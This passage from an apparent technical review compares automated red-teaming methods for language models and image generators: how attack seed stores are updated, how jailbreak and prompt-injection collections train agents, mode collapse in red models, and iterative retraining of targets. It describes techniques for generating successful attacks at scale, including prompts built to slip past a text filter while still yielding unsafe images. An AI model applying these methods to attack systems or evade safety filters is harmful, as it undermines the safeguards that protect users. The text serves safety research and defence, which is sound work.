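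Guo and colleagues write that over-refusal rose by 5.62% with MTSA, but their results table shows Zephyr's XSTest score improving from 0.283 to 0.231. They don't explain the discrepancy.

OpenAI's result is the most relevant to a widely used product, but it is the company's own assessment. OpenAI reports six times fewer failures on its hardest direct prompt injection benchmark, and Help Net Security reports that capability and over-refusal scores did not change, without giving the figures. If both results hold, the target became more robust with little loss of capability or increase in over-refusal. For an agent, the over-refusal tests would also need to include legitimate instructions in files and web pages, since a user may want the agent to follow them.

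### Forgetting across rounds

Fine-tuning a model on new examples can make it worse at things it learned earlier. In a loop, the target might learn to resist the third round's attacks while becoming vulnerable again to those from the first. This could happen in MART because each update trains the target only on replies from the current round.

MART's violation rates on fixed tests fell in every round, but an average can fall even if the target forgets some of what it learned earlier. The net drop of eight violations on SafeEval in round 4 could reflect 20 fixed failures and 12 new ones. To find out, researchers would need to track individual prompts or save attacks from each round and rerun them on later targets.

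The SEAS results come close to a test of forgetting. The original red model's success rate fell with every update to the target, from 54.9% to 3.1%, and the next red model's attacks also succeeded less and less often. These results show no sign of forgetting, though three rounds may be too few for it to appear.

To keep the target from forgetting how to resist earlier attacks, Yun and colleagues store the successful attacks from all rounds and use the whole store in each update. This also helps the search, because the red model restarts after every update and would probably waste the round finding the easy attacks again if the target had forgotten how to resist them. At the end, the researchers fine-tune the target on attacks drawn from all the rounds, so that the order of the updates doesn't bias the final model. They did not compare this with keeping the target from the last update.

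Diao and colleagues compared updating the target over three rounds with training the original target once, using the same settings, on the data from all three rounds. The target trained once did worse on all three safety tests and both tests of general ability. On SEAS-Test, 26.8% of its replies were unsafe, compared with 7.0% for the target updated three times.

Diao and colleagues attribute this to each update giving the next a better starting point. The type of training may matter too. Later versions of the target wrote the replies in the later pairs, and the original target might rarely give such replies, in which case teaching it to avoid them would do little good. This is less of a problem for Active Attacks, which pairs each attack with a refusal instead of relying on the target's past mistakes.

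A loop can also combine the two approaches by continuing to fine-tune the current target and including old attacks in every update. Yun and colleagues do this during their search, but neither they nor Diao and colleagues tested how much the old attacks help.

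## How the seed database is updated

The red model starts its search from the seeds in the database and writes variations on them. Successful attacks added to the database therefore influence every later round.

Reusing successful attacks as seeds can narrow the search even if the red model's weights never change. Suppose the seeds cover four kinds of attack equally, and each new prompt is the same kind as its seed. One kind works 40% of the time and the other three work 10% of the time. If each round's successes become the next round's seeds and the target stays the same, the stronger kind makes up 57% of the seeds after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three. The other three kinds still work 10% of the time, but few new prompts use them.

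### FLIRT and its list of four prompts

In FLIRT, the seed database is a list of four example prompts, and the loop learns only by updating this list. Mehrabi and colleagues used GPT-Neo, an open language model with 2.7 billion weights, as the red model, and mainly targeted versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. The red model reads an instruction and the four examples, then writes a new prompt. The target produces an image from it, and two classifiers estimate the probability that the image is unsafe. If either classifier flags the image, the new prompt becomes a candidate for the list.

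Mehrabi and colleagues compared four rules for updating the list:

- **First in, first out.** The new prompt joins the end of the list and the oldest one leaves. After four successes, none of the hand-written seeds remain, so later prompts can drift away from the original aim.
- **Last in, first out.** Each success replaces only the most recent entry, so three of the seeds stay for the whole run.
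- **Scoring.** The new prompt replaces the lowest-scoring example, provided that it scores higher.
- **Scoring with last in, first out.** The new prompt replaces the most recent entry only if this improves the list's score. If the list goes four iterations without a change, the rule forces a replacement.

To see the difference, suppose the list contains prompts A (score 0.9), B (0.4), C (0.7) and D (0.8). The red model then finds two more successful prompts, E (0.6) and F (0.5).

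| | First in, first out | Last in, first out | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| After E | B, C, D, E | A, B, C, E | A, E, C, D |
| After F | C, D, E, F | A, B, C, F | A, E, C, D |

The first-in, first-out rule discards A, the strongest attack, because it is the oldest. The scoring rule discards B, the weakest, and then rejects F because all four remaining examples score higher. Scoring never makes the list worse, but the list becomes harder to change, and the red model keeps imitating the same four prompts.

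The score can also include a diversity term, which is the sum of the differences between every pair of prompts in the list. Suppose A, B, C and D all differ from each other by 0.8, while E is a rewording of A that differs from it by only 0.1 and from the others by 0.8. Replacing B with E would raise the total effectiveness by 0.2 but lower the total diversity by 0.7. If diversity has a weight of 0.5, the weighted loss is 0.35, which is larger than the gain, so the rule rejects E.

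The table gives the results of 1,000 iterations on three versions of Stable Diffusion, averaged over three sets of seeds. The scoring rule here rewarded only effectiveness. The numbers in brackets are the percentages of unique prompts.

| Rule | No added protection | Medium protection | Maximum protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| First in, first out | 54.2% (40.3) | 54.7% (66.8) | 46.7% (47.3) |
| Last in, first out | 63.1% (94.2) | 49.8% (96.8) | 33.3% (97.2) |
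| Scoring | 85.2% (57.1) | 90.8% (30.8) | 41.0% (88.8) |
| Scoring with last in, first out | 69.7% (97.3) | 56.3% (95.1) | 34.6% (96.8) |
| Few-shot prompting from a fixed pool | 33.6% (97.8) | 23.9% (98.7) | 14.1% (98.0) |

The last row shows the few-shot method of Perez and colleagues, which takes its examples from a pool of zero-shot prompts. If that pool contains few good attacks, the red model has few good examples to imitate, whereas FLIRT can use each successful attack it finds as an example for later ones.

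The rule with the highest success rate can find fewer different attacks than a rule with a lower one. On the version with medium protection, 90.8% of the scoring rule's 1,000 prompts worked, but only 30.8% were unique, so it found at most 308 different attacks. Scoring with last in, first out had a success rate of 56.3%, but only 49 of its 1,000 prompts were repeats, so it found at least 514. These counts can still overstate variety, because prompts that differ by a single word count as unique.

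The seeds made a large difference to the success rate. In one test on plain Stable Diffusion, over 40% of the scoring rule's prompts succeeded when none of the four seeds did, and over 90% succeeded when two of the seeds did. In another test, the success rate fell from 93.2% to 69.5% when the researchers made the seeds and the instruction less descriptive.

Mehrabi and colleagues also used the scoring rule to look for attacks that a prompt filter would miss, by adding a reward for prompts that a text classifier labeled harmless. The share of toxic prompts fell from 82.7% to 6.7%, but 53.6% of the prompts still produced unsafe images.

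Errors by the judge can put weak attacks into the list. In a test of this, 5%, 10% or 20% of the classifiers' verdicts were randomly reversed, and the scoring rule's success rate fell from 93.2% to 89.0%, 87.9% and 77.6%. If those rates were also calculated from the reversed verdicts, the reversals alone would have lowered them to about 89%, 85% and 76%, so the errors seem to have done very little harm to the search itself. But real judges' errors are less random. If a judge keeps wrongly flagging one kind of image, prompts for that kind could take over the list.

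Amazon, where Mehrabi and colleagues developed FLIRT, adapted it to test its own Nova models. *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (Amazon, 2025) describes how human evaluators first identify seed prompts that might break one of the company's rules on matters such as safety, fairness and privacy. For each area, a red model uses some of the seeds to write new prompts, and the successful ones go into the next round. Running the areas separately keeps an easy one from crowding out the rest. Amazon also uses the loop to look for false refusals, and to generate tests in several languages, over several turns and with inputs other than text. The paper is evidence that a company uses the method in production, but it doesn't show how well the method works there because it gives no success rates for the loop.

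### A separate slot for each kind of attack

A larger store can prevent crowding by reserving space for each kind of attack. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy et al., 2024) arranges the store as a grid of ten harm categories and ten attack styles. Each of the 100 combinations has one slot, which holds the best prompt found so far. A role-play prompt about fraud therefore can't replace a misspelled prompt about self-harm, even if it works better.

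In each iteration, the loop picks a stored prompt at random and a different slot to fill, favouring slots whose current prompts score poorly. The red model rewrites the stored prompt twice, first to match the slot's category of harm and then to match its style. If the result shares too many short word sequences with the stored prompt, the loop discards it. Otherwise, the target answers the new prompt, and a judge compares that answer with the target's answer to the slot's current prompt. The loop stores whichever prompt drew the more unsafe answer in the slot.

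The judge compares answers instead of scoring them because numerical scores have a maximum. Once a stored prompt reaches the maximum, no new prompt can score higher, even if it draws a worse answer. Samvelyan and colleagues also note that language models agree with people more often when they compare two answers than when they score one. Their judge votes several times on each pair, with the answers in different orders, in case it favours whichever comes first.

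After 2,000 iterations, about 92% of the stored prompts worked against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% worked against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. These figures aren't comparable with FLIRT's success rate, which covers every prompt the red model wrote. The *Rainbow Teaming* figures cover only the 100 prompts in the final grid, so they could be high even if most of the prompts tried during the search failed.

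The researchers also tested whether attacks of one kind help find attacks of another. One variant of the loop ignored the stored prompts and wrote each attack from scratch. Another used a stored prompt only to write a new one for the same slot. Both did worse than the full method, so moving an attack from one category or style to another seems to help.

The grid has no slots for kinds of attack its designers didn't think of. The loop also files each prompt under the category and style it asked the red model for, without checking that the prompt matches. This avoids depending on a classifier that might be wrong, but the same trick could end up in several slots under different labels.

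Keeping one prompt per slot also throws away many working attacks that could help retrain the target. *RainbowPlus* (2025) lets each slot hold several prompts. A new prompt must score at least 0.6, and its wording must not overlap too much with other prompts. The overlap check matters more here because a slot with no size limit could fill up with copies.

### Learning which ingredients to combine

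A seed database can also store the parts of attacks separately, to be combined when needed. WildJailbreak, a public dataset, contains harmful requests and, separately, tactics for disguising a request. WildTeaming, an earlier system, picked requests and tactics from it at random and asked a language model to write an attack from each combination. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo et al., 2026) replaced the random choice with a method that learns from earlier results.

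The method's seed database has 50,500 requests and 13,311 tactics, which make about 672 million request-tactic pairs. With two tactics per request, there are more than 8 trillion combinations. No loop can try them all, so the method uses a small neural network to predict which ones will work. The network has about 2,200 weights and takes shortened embeddings of the request and the tactic as input. A success with one combination therefore raises the predictions for others with similar meanings.

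In each trial, the system draws 500 combinations at random and picks one by Thompson sampling. The network predicts each combination's success rate and gives a standard deviation for that prediction. The system then draws a random score for each combination from a normal distribution with the predicted rate as its mean and that standard deviation, and picks the combination with the highest score. Suppose one combination has a predicted rate of 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and another has 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.3. The second will get the higher score about a quarter of the time, so the system still tries combinations whose success rates are uncertain.

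Zymet and colleagues tested a "subtle" setting, which explores more, and an "aggressive" one, which concentrates on what has worked. The table gives the success rate over 10,000 trials, with the number of different requests among the successful attacks in brackets.

| Target | Random choice | Subtle | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 25.2% (2,408) | 36.3% (3,021) | 56.7% (2,613) |
| Llama-3-70B | 8.8% (864) | 15.5% (1,321) | 45.0% (1,052) |
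| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.3% (1,763) | 24.7% (2,240) | 55.8% (1,900) |

Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer* reports that the method more than doubled the success rate of random choice, but only the aggressive setting did so. That setting also produced a lot of repetition. Against Llama-3-70B, it had about five times as many successes as random choice, but they covered only 22% more requests. The subtle setting had about a third as many successes as the aggressive one but covered more requests. The subtle setting is probably better for a developer who wants a broad list of weaknesses.

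The system never reuses a combination of request and tactic that has already worked, but it can pair the same request with another tactic, so it repeats some requests. Using three tactics at a time reduced this repetition. Against Llama-3.3-70B, the aggressive setting then had fewer successes (3,711 instead of 5,579) but covered more distinct requests (2,725 instead of 1,900).

The trained network was partly useful against other targets. After training on Mistral-7B, it attacked Llama-3-70B with no further training and succeeded 18.4% of the time in the subtle setting and 25.4% in the aggressive one, compared with 8.8% for random choice.

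On HarmBench, the method found a working attack for all 400 harmful requests against Mistral-7B and for 93.4% of them against Llama-3-70B. The best earlier method in the comparison, AutoDAN-Turbo, reached 97.6% and 67.2%. These rates are high partly because up to 150 attempts were allowed per request. The figures for the other methods came from earlier publications, as Help Net Security points out, so Zymet and colleagues didn't run them under the same conditions.

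### Near-duplicates in the store

Zorz (20 November 2026) reported in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that, in three of four tests, agents trained on a larger collection of prompt injections were easier to hijack than agents trained on a smaller one.

In *PIPETTE*, the study behind this report, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) used two published red models, RL-Hammer and PISmith, to attack two small agents on 560 practice tasks. They stored every injection that worked at any point in the red models' training. They then retrained a fresh copy of each agent on each stored collection, once by reinforcement learning and once by supervised fine-tuning.

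They tested with 40 tasks from another benchmark, AgentDojo, and three attack methods not used in training. One method inserts fixed text, and the other two rewrite their injections up to about 250 times per task. The table shows how many of the 40 tasks the most successful method hijacked. It includes a third collection, from a red model that He and colleagues designed themselves.

| Agent and source of attacks | Stored attacks | Practice tasks hijacked | Test tasks hijacked, reinforcement learning | Test tasks hijacked, supervised fine-tuning |
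|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer | 4,282 | 33.4% | 11 | 6 |
| Qwen3-4B, PISmith | 7,132 | 68.8% | 19 | 5 |
| Qwen3-4B, PIPETTE | 8,299 | 70.5% | 8 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RL-Hammer | 1,671 | 25.2% | 10 | 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PISmith | 1,783 | 27.3% | 11 | 8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PIPETTE | 2,112 | 41.1% | 4 | 2 |

PISmith's larger collections gave worse results than RL-Hammer's in three of the four comparisons, but two of those differences are only one or two tasks. Both are for the Llama agent, where the collections were almost the same size. Most of the evidence therefore comes from one result, 19 hijacked tasks compared with 11, and that difference is borderline in such a small test. PIPETTE's collections were the largest and gave the best defence every time. The results suggest that the size of a collection is a poor guide to its usefulness, but they don't show that more attacks make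 an agent weaker.

He et al. think that PISmith's collection contained many versions of a few tricks, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished. They point out that PISmith reduces its reward for exploration once its attacks start to work. RL-Hammer has a diversity reward, but its developers found that the red model could earn it by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. Storing every successful attack passes this lack of variety, known as mode collapse, on to the target's training data.

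To test this explanation, the researchers had a language model describe the trick behind each stored attack, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. They reduced these descriptions to 32 basic techniques. Another language model then rated how well the most relevant techniques explained a new attack, and the researchers rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1. A collection that keeps gaining new tricks should get better at explaining unfamiliar attacks. For the Qwen agent, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, while PISmith's stopped rising early in training. PIPETTE's collection reached about 0.60.

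PIPETTE uses the same score to reward its red model. A successful attack earns an extra reward of 1 minus its score, so one that known techniques explain almost completely, with a score of 0.9, earns 0.1. A failed attack earns nothing. Every 25 training steps, the researchers rebuild the list of techniques, adding only descriptions from attacks that score below 0.5. They keep the old descriptions so that the red model can't earn the reward again by going back to an earlier trick. Every successful attack goes into the agent's training data, whatever its score.

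The explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't separate it from other causes. PIPETTE's red model was trained on 12 tasks per step, while the other two were trained on four, so its collection may be better partly because it covers more tasks. He et al. didn't check the language model's ratings against human ones, and they don't claim that repeated tricks fully explain the results. They chose the 40 test tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B, so the rates don't indicate how often an agent would fail on ordinary tasks.

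### Deciding what to add

An attack must work at least once to become a new seed, but one success can be luck. Suppose the red model writes 1,000 prompts, of which 50 work 80% of the time and 950 work 2% of the time. If the loop tries each prompt once, it will store about 40 of the reliable attacks and 19 of the others. If it requires two successes in two tries, it will store about 32 of the reliable attacks and almost none of the others. An attack that works 2% of the time still exposes a weakness and may be worth training on, but it makes a poor starting point for new attacks.

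The loop also needs to check that an attack is still about the harm it was meant to test. Zymet and colleagues use a classifier for this. If an attack is off-topic, the system discards it and restarts the trial with a new combination.

Removing duplicates is harder because the comparisons used for diversity scores fail in the same ways here. Comparing wording misses paraphrases, and comparing embeddings can miss repeated tricks. He and colleagues note that when two injections use the same trick on different tasks, details such as email addresses can make the full texts look unrelated. Comparing descriptions of the trick avoids this problem, but it takes extra calls to a language model, and the descriptions may be wrong.

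A developer could keep the duplicates and have the loop group attacks by technique, choose a group at random and then choose an attack from it. A technique with 1,000 versions would then start no more new attacks than one with ten. The same method would balance the target's training data while keeping the variety of wording within each group.

### Re-scoring old attacks

Once the target has been retrained, the scores in the seed database are out of date. In the earlier example, prompt A scored 0.9. Even if it would now score only 0.1, FLIRT's scoring rule would keep it and reject a new prompt that scores 0.5. The same thing can happen in a grid if the judge compares a new answer with one that the old target gave. The loop therefore needs to run the stored attacks on the current target before using their scores again. This takes 100 replies for a grid like the one in *Rainbow Teaming*, but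 more than 8,000 agent runs for PIPETTE's collection.

MART needs less re-scoring because its seeds are always the previous round's successes, but it drops older attacks that might start working again after a later update. A loop could avoid this by moving attacks that no longer work to a separate list and trying them on each new version of the target. Amazon similarly adds to its internal benchmarks as red-teaming finds new problems, partly to check that known problems don't return.

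### Keeping test prompts out

If a test prompt gets into the seed database, both the prompt and the red model's variations of it can end up in the target's training data. The target may then do well on the test because it was trained on those prompts. Removing exact copies of the test prompts doesn't solve this, because the variations remain in the training data.

Splitting the attacks into training and test sets after the loop has finished is also risky. If one seed produced 20 similar attacks, a random split that puts a fifth of all attacks in the test set has about a 99% chance of putting some of the 20 in each set. It is safer to split the original seeds before the first round, as MART (Ge et al.) does, and keep each attack in the same set as its seed.

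He and colleagues used separate benchmarks for training and testing, with no user task or attacker's task in common. They also excluded the simple attacks they had used to prepare the models for training from the test. But the training benchmark is an extension of the test benchmark, so the two share tools, such as those for email and banking, and some of the attackers' goals are similar. The test shows how the agents handle new tasks and new attack methods in a fairly familiar setting.

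## What happens when the target never changes

Most of the red models described so far trained against a fixed target, and many ended up repeating a few kinds of attack. Poor exploration is part of the reason, but a red model can also repeat itself because it has solved its training problem correctly. In that case, a better search algorithm won't help.

### A perfect red model can still collapse

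Suppose the reference model writes three kinds of prompt: harmless questions (90%), requests for somebody's home address (9%) and requests for an insult about a nationality (1%). Against one target, these score 0, 0.9 and 0.8 respectively. Both kinds of attack work well, and a developer would want to know about them.

Under the standard objective, the best red model multiplies each kind's share by exp(score/*β*) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The table shows this for *β* = 0.1.

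| Kind of prompt | Share in reference model | Score | Share × exp(score/0.1) | Share in best red model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless questions | 90% | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1% |
| Home addresses | 9% | 0.9 | 729.3 | 96.0% |
| Insults | 1% | 0.8 | 29.8 | 3.9% |

The best red model generates requests for addresses 24 times as often as requests for insults. The reference model already generated them 9 times as often, and the small difference in score multiplies that ratio by 2.7.

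Now suppose the developer retrains the target until requests for addresses score only 0.05. The fourth-column figure for addresses falls from 729.3 to 0.15, while the figure for insults stays at 29.8. The best red model now sends requests for insults 97% of the time and for addresses 0.5% of the time. It switches because the old attack has stopped working, even without any reward for novelty.

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) shows more generally that a collapsed model is often the correct solution to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, whichever algorithm is used. Changing *β* doesn't solve the problem. In the example, the ratio of addresses to insults is 9 × exp(0.1/*β*), which is more than 9 for every *β*. If the two attacks had equal scores, the ratio would be exactly 9, however weak the penalty.

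*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to reach the opposite conclusion, that the penalty prevents mode collapse. Its reasoning is that if the reference model gives every option some probability, the best model does too. The proof is correct, but the probability can be too small to matter. With *β* = 0.01, only about 1 in 200,000 prompts from the best red model in the example would be requests for an insult, so a sample of 1,024 prompts would almost certainly contain none.

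### Changing the reward instead of the target

Changing the reward, like retraining the target, can change which red model is best. GX-Chen and colleagues raise the reward of good but rare outputs until the best model writes them as often as good common ones. In the example, an insult would need a reward of 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 9, or about 1.12, and the best red model would then split its attacks equally between insults and addresses. The researchers tested this on language models and a model that designs molecules, and found that outputs became more varied without getting worse.

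*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also traces collapse to the objective, and describes the KL penalty as only pushing against it. It proposes dividing the reward for each outcome by the probability that the model gives that outcome, so that the model chooses outcomes in proportion to their rewards. If each kind of prompt is treated as one outcome, the model would choose addresses 53% of the time and insults 47% of the time.

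Direct evidence from red-teaming shows that a better reward helps even when the target is fixed. Kwon and colleagues replaced the reference model's probability in the GFlowNet reward with a cut-off. They average the log-probabilities of the seven least likely tokens in a prompt, and give the prompt no reward if the average is too low. This removes most gibberish but treats common and rare prompts alike as long as they pass. With their training method, the number of distinct attacks in 1,024 prompts rose from 20 to 108. With neither the reference probability nor the cut-off, the red model found no successful attacks, because the judge scored gibberish at around 0.2 to 0.3 and training got stuck there.

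A fixed target is therefore only part of the problem. But none of these changes to the reward can help with an attack the red model never writes. If the red model has settled on requests for addresses, a larger reward for insults has no effect until it happens to try one. Retraining the target removes the reward for repeating the old attack, though it doesn't help the red model find a new one either.

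### What a narrow set of attacks costs

Collapse against a fixed target does three kinds of harm, and a developer may suffer from one without the others.

When the target never changes, the red model stops exploring and finds few distinct failures. In their main comparison, Kwon and colleagues grouped successful prompts with similar embeddings and counted each group as one distinct attack. A red model trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, succeeded 91.7% of the time but produced only three distinct attacks. A GFlowNet succeeded 93.8% of the time and produced about 18, while their own full method succeeded 92.6% of the time and produced 134. The success rates are almost the same, but the full method found about 45 times as many distinct attacks as PPO.

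The attacks can also become fitted to one model. The GFlowNet's attacks worked 93.8% of the time on the small Qwen model it had trained against, but only 11.3% of the time on Gemma 3 4B and 32.2% on Llama 3.2 3B, with large differences between runs on Llama. Gemma and Llama don't seem to be harder to attack in general, since prompts from a red model that had seen only a few examples and had not trained against any target worked 2.5% of the time on Qwen, 2.6% on Gemma and 3.3% on Llama. Variety did not prevent the drop, since the attacks from Kwon and colleagues' own method worked only 15% of the time on each of Gemma and Llama. The drop matters little to a developer who wants to repair that one Qwen model, but it makes the attacks a poor test of any other model.

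A target trained on a narrow set of attacks can remain vulnerable to other kinds. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B to refuse attacks from a red model trained with REINFORCE. The fine-tuned model withstood all attacks from that red model and from one trained with novelty rewards, but only 61% of those from a GFlowNet and 28% of those from Active Attacks. A developer who tested it only with the red model used in training would have measured an attack success rate of zero.

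### Retraining the target during the search

Active Attacks deals with all this by changing the target while the red model is still searching. One run goes as follows:

1. The red model attacks the target for 1,000 training steps and learns from the judge's scores as a GFlowNet. Prompts that score above a threshold go into a permanent collection.
2. The researchers fine-tune the target to refuse every prompt in the collection.
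3. The red model goes back to its starting weights, and the researchers empty its replay buffer, the store of earlier prompts and scores that it trains on.
4. The search begins again against the retrained target.

The researchers run five rounds of search, with four rounds of retraining between them. They then train one more red model to imitate the pooled attacks from all the rounds, and fine-tune the target on 1,024 prompts from that model.

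Without the reset, a collapsed red model may write almost nothing but the attack that has just stopped working, so it would begin the next round with almost no reward to learn from. Resetting it to its starting weights restores the other kinds of prompt to their original share of its output. Emptying the buffer also helps because its scores came from the old target, and keeping them would train the red model to repeat attacks that no longer succeed.

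Yun and colleagues used Qwen2.5-1.5B as the red model and ran Active Attacks against four chat models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights. Llama Guard 2 was the judge, and a reply counted as harmful if the judge gave it a probability of harm above 0.5. Active Attacks had the same number of queries to the judge as the other reinforcement learning methods in the comparison. In the Qwen experiment, the extra fine-tuning added 5.76% to the training time.

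### How well the retrained targets held up

For the main test, the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of each target on each method's attacks, then tried every method's attacks on every copy. The table gives the defence rate, which is the share of attacks that the target withstands, averaged over the four targets and three runs. Its last column also covers two weaker sources of attacks, a red model prompted with five examples and one trained only by imitation.

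| Target fine-tuned on attacks from | REINFORCE attacks | Novelty-reward attacks | GFlowNet attacks | Active Attacks | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No method | 7.9% | 18.5% | 3.5% | 11.3% | 39.59% |
| REINFORCE | 99.98% | 83.0% | 62.9% | 45.0% | 81.48% |
| Novelty rewards | 86.6% | 100% | 60.8% | 51.5% | 82.86% |
| GFlowNet | 93.4% | 83.6% | 97.9% | 71.9% | 91.00% |
| GFlowNet with Active Attacks | 100% | 99.3% | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.71% |

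The averages in the last column make every target look safer than it is. The original targets already withstood about 98% of the attacks from the two weaker sources, so a third of each average was near its maximum before any retraining. Each average also includes attacks from the same method that supplied the training data, which raises every method's score in its own row.

Active Attacks still does better without these advantages. Against attacks from REINFORCE and novelty rewards, which neither GFlowNet version had trained on, the defence rate was 99.6% with Active Attacks and 88.5% with the plain GFlowNet. This is good evidence that the pooled attacks covered more of the targets' weaknesses. Yun and colleagues also added periodic retraining to REINFORCE and to novelty rewards, which produced a stronger attacker in both cases, so the benefit doesn't depend on using a GFlowNet.

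The same prompts also helped protect larger models. The researchers fine-tuned nine other models, with 3 to 70 billion weights, on 1,024 prompts from the search against the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model. Defence rates ranged from 97.5% to 99.4%. With the plain GFlowNet's prompts, they ranged from 56.2% to 99.7% and averaged 77%. The plain GFlowNet's prompts did slightly better on one model, Llama 3.1 8B. On all three larger Qwen models, they gave a weaker defence than prompts from the red model that had seen only five examples, although results varied a lot between runs.

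This could save a lot of computing, since a developer can search for attacks against a small model and train a large one on them. But the test attacks also came from searches against the small Qwen model, so the results show that the larger models learned to refuse attacks of that sort, not how they would do against a red model trained to attack them.

### The claim of a 400-fold gain

The abstract of *Active Attacks* reports a more than 400-fold gain over GFlowNets in "cross-attack success rates". Yun and colleagues repeat the claim in their abstract for the machine learning conference ICML.

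The 400-fold figure comes from two tests on copies of the Qwen target. Prompts from Active Attacks succeeded 31.28% of the time against the copy trained on the GFlowNet's attacks. The GFlowNet's prompts succeeded 0.07% of the time against the copy trained on Active Attacks' prompts. The ratio of the two rates is about 447. Both the attacker and the target differ between the tests, so the ratio reflects both a broader attack and a stronger defence, not a 400-fold increase in any one attack's success rate.

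The ratio is also very unstable because 0.07% is close to zero. If each of the three runs used 1,024 test prompts, that rate means about two successful attacks out of 3,072, and two more would have halved the ratio. The ratio is about 40 for the Gemma target and about 120 for Mistral. It cannot be calculated for Llama because none of the GFlowNet's prompts succeeded.

A fairer way to compare two attackers is to test both on the same target, ideally one that hasn't been trained on attacks from either. On the copies trained on REINFORCE's attacks, Active Attacks succeeded 55.0% of the time and the GFlowNet 37.2%. On the copies trained on attacks from novelty rewards, the figures were 48.5% and 39.2%. Active Attacks was therefore 1.2 to 1.5 times as successful on these copies. On the original targets, it was a little less successful than the GFlowNet, at 88.8% compared with 96.6%, which isn't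 surprising because its later attacks came from searches in which the easiest attacks no longer worked.

Success rates can also differ by a huge ratio when the target is fixed. Kwon and colleagues compared their improved GFlowNet with the ordinary one, using the same red model and target as Yun and colleagues but a newer judge. With the target fixed throughout the search, the improved version had a success rate of 22.53% and the ordinary one 0.03%, a ratio of about 750. The comparison did not include Active Attacks, so it isn't clear which method covers more weaknesses. The two could probably be combined, since the improved GFlowNet keeps the reward from favouring common prompts and Active Attacks keeps the red model from staying with attacks it has already found.

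The percentages describe the result better than the ratio does. Averaged over the four targets, 28% of Active Attacks' prompts still worked after training on the GFlowNet's attacks, but only 0.24% of the GFlowNet's still worked after training on Active Attacks' prompts. The difference appeared on every target.

### What a moving target leaves unsolved

Retraining the target does not correct the judge's errors. In the main experiments, Llama Guard 2 was used to reward the red model, test whether each defence had worked, and sort the prompts into harm categories. If it fails to detect a kind of harm, requests for that harm earn no reward in any round.

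False alarms may do more damage when the target is retrained. A red model with a fixed target can get stuck on one harmless question that the judge wrongly flags. In Active Attacks, the target learns to refuse such a question, so the red model searches for something else that scores well, which may be another false alarm. Each round could therefore increase the risk of over-refusal.

The judge also had little text to assess, because the experiments limited replies to 30 tokens. Many of the printed examples stop just after the target has agreed to help, or partway through the first item in a list. The judge can therefore mistake a reply for a successful attack when only harmless advice would have followed, or for a safe one when dangerous details would have come after an opening warning.

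Yun and colleagues repeated the search against Qwen with a different judge, HarmAug-Guard. Active Attacks succeeded 87% of the time with an embedding distance of 0.53, compared with 82% and 0.47 for the plain GFlowNet. The method therefore works with more than one judge, but each run used a single judge throughout, so that judge's mistakes would have affected every round.

The other limitation is that the developer repairs the target only against attacks the red model can find. Suppose the reference model in the earlier example also writes a fourth kind of attack, which scores 0.8, once in a million prompts. Against the original target, the best red model would write this attack about four times in a million. Once the developer has reduced the scores of both addresses and insults to 0.05, the rate rises to 0.28%, or about three prompts in a sample of 1,024. Retraining the target therefore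 makes a rare attack much easier to find, at least for an ideal red model.

A real red model has to write the attack before it can learn that the attack works. Each round of Active Attacks has 1,000 steps with 128 prompts each. Even if all 128,000 prompts were new, a red model that wrote this attack once in a million prompts would have only a 12% chance of finding it in a round. Each reset returns the red model to the same reference model, so the chance over five rounds would be 47%. Five rounds would almost certainly miss an attack that the reference model writes once in a billion prompts.

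The red model's prompts were limited to 20 tokens, about one sentence, which leaves little room for an elaborate role-play or a long document with a buried instruction. The red model also sent only one message, so it could not build up to a request over several turns. The other red models in the comparison had the same length limit, so the defence rate of 99.71% is for short, single requests.

These limits make it hard to interpret how attack diversity changed during the search. It increased with each round and levelled off after five. Yun and colleagues take this as a sign that a few rounds of retraining are enough to cover the different kinds of attack. It could also mean that this red model had run out of attacks it could find, as MART's did after four rounds, while the target still had other weaknesses.

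All the attacks in the final tests also came from red models trained before the final target existed. A new red model trained against that target might find attacks that none of the earlier ones had produced. In SEAS, for example, the final target did well on fixed prompts but badly against the newest red model.

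## Training the red model and the target together

Developers can keep the red model up to date by training it and the target in the same run, so that each trains against a version of the other that has adapted to it. MART and SEAS retrain both models, but only after collecting a whole round of attacks. Most newer methods update the models every few training steps.

### The contest as a game

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, write the contest in the min-max form of game theory:

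min over *A*, max over *T*, of the average of *r*(*x*, *y*)

The red model *A* sends an attack *x*, and the target *T* gives a reply *y*. The reward *r* is −1 for an unsafe reply, 0 for a plain refusal and up to 1 for a reply that is safe and useful. The target tries to raise the average reward and the red model tries to lower it, so the game is zero-sum.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only its own. Liu and colleagues prove that at an equilibrium of this game, the target replies safely to every prompt. If some prompt drew an unsafe reply, the red model could bring the average down to −1 by sending it every time, so at an equilibrium the average would already be −1. But the target could then raise it to 0 by refusing everything, so the pair would not be an equilibrium.

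The theorem doesn't show that training will reach an equilibrium, and "safe" means safe according to the reward model. The proof also assumes that the target gives one fixed reply to each prompt. If the target samples its replies, the same argument shows only that the average reward for each prompt is at least 0. A target that gave an unsafe reply with a reward of −1 20% of the time, and a reply with a reward of 0.5 the rest of the time, would average 0.2, so the theorem would not rule it out.

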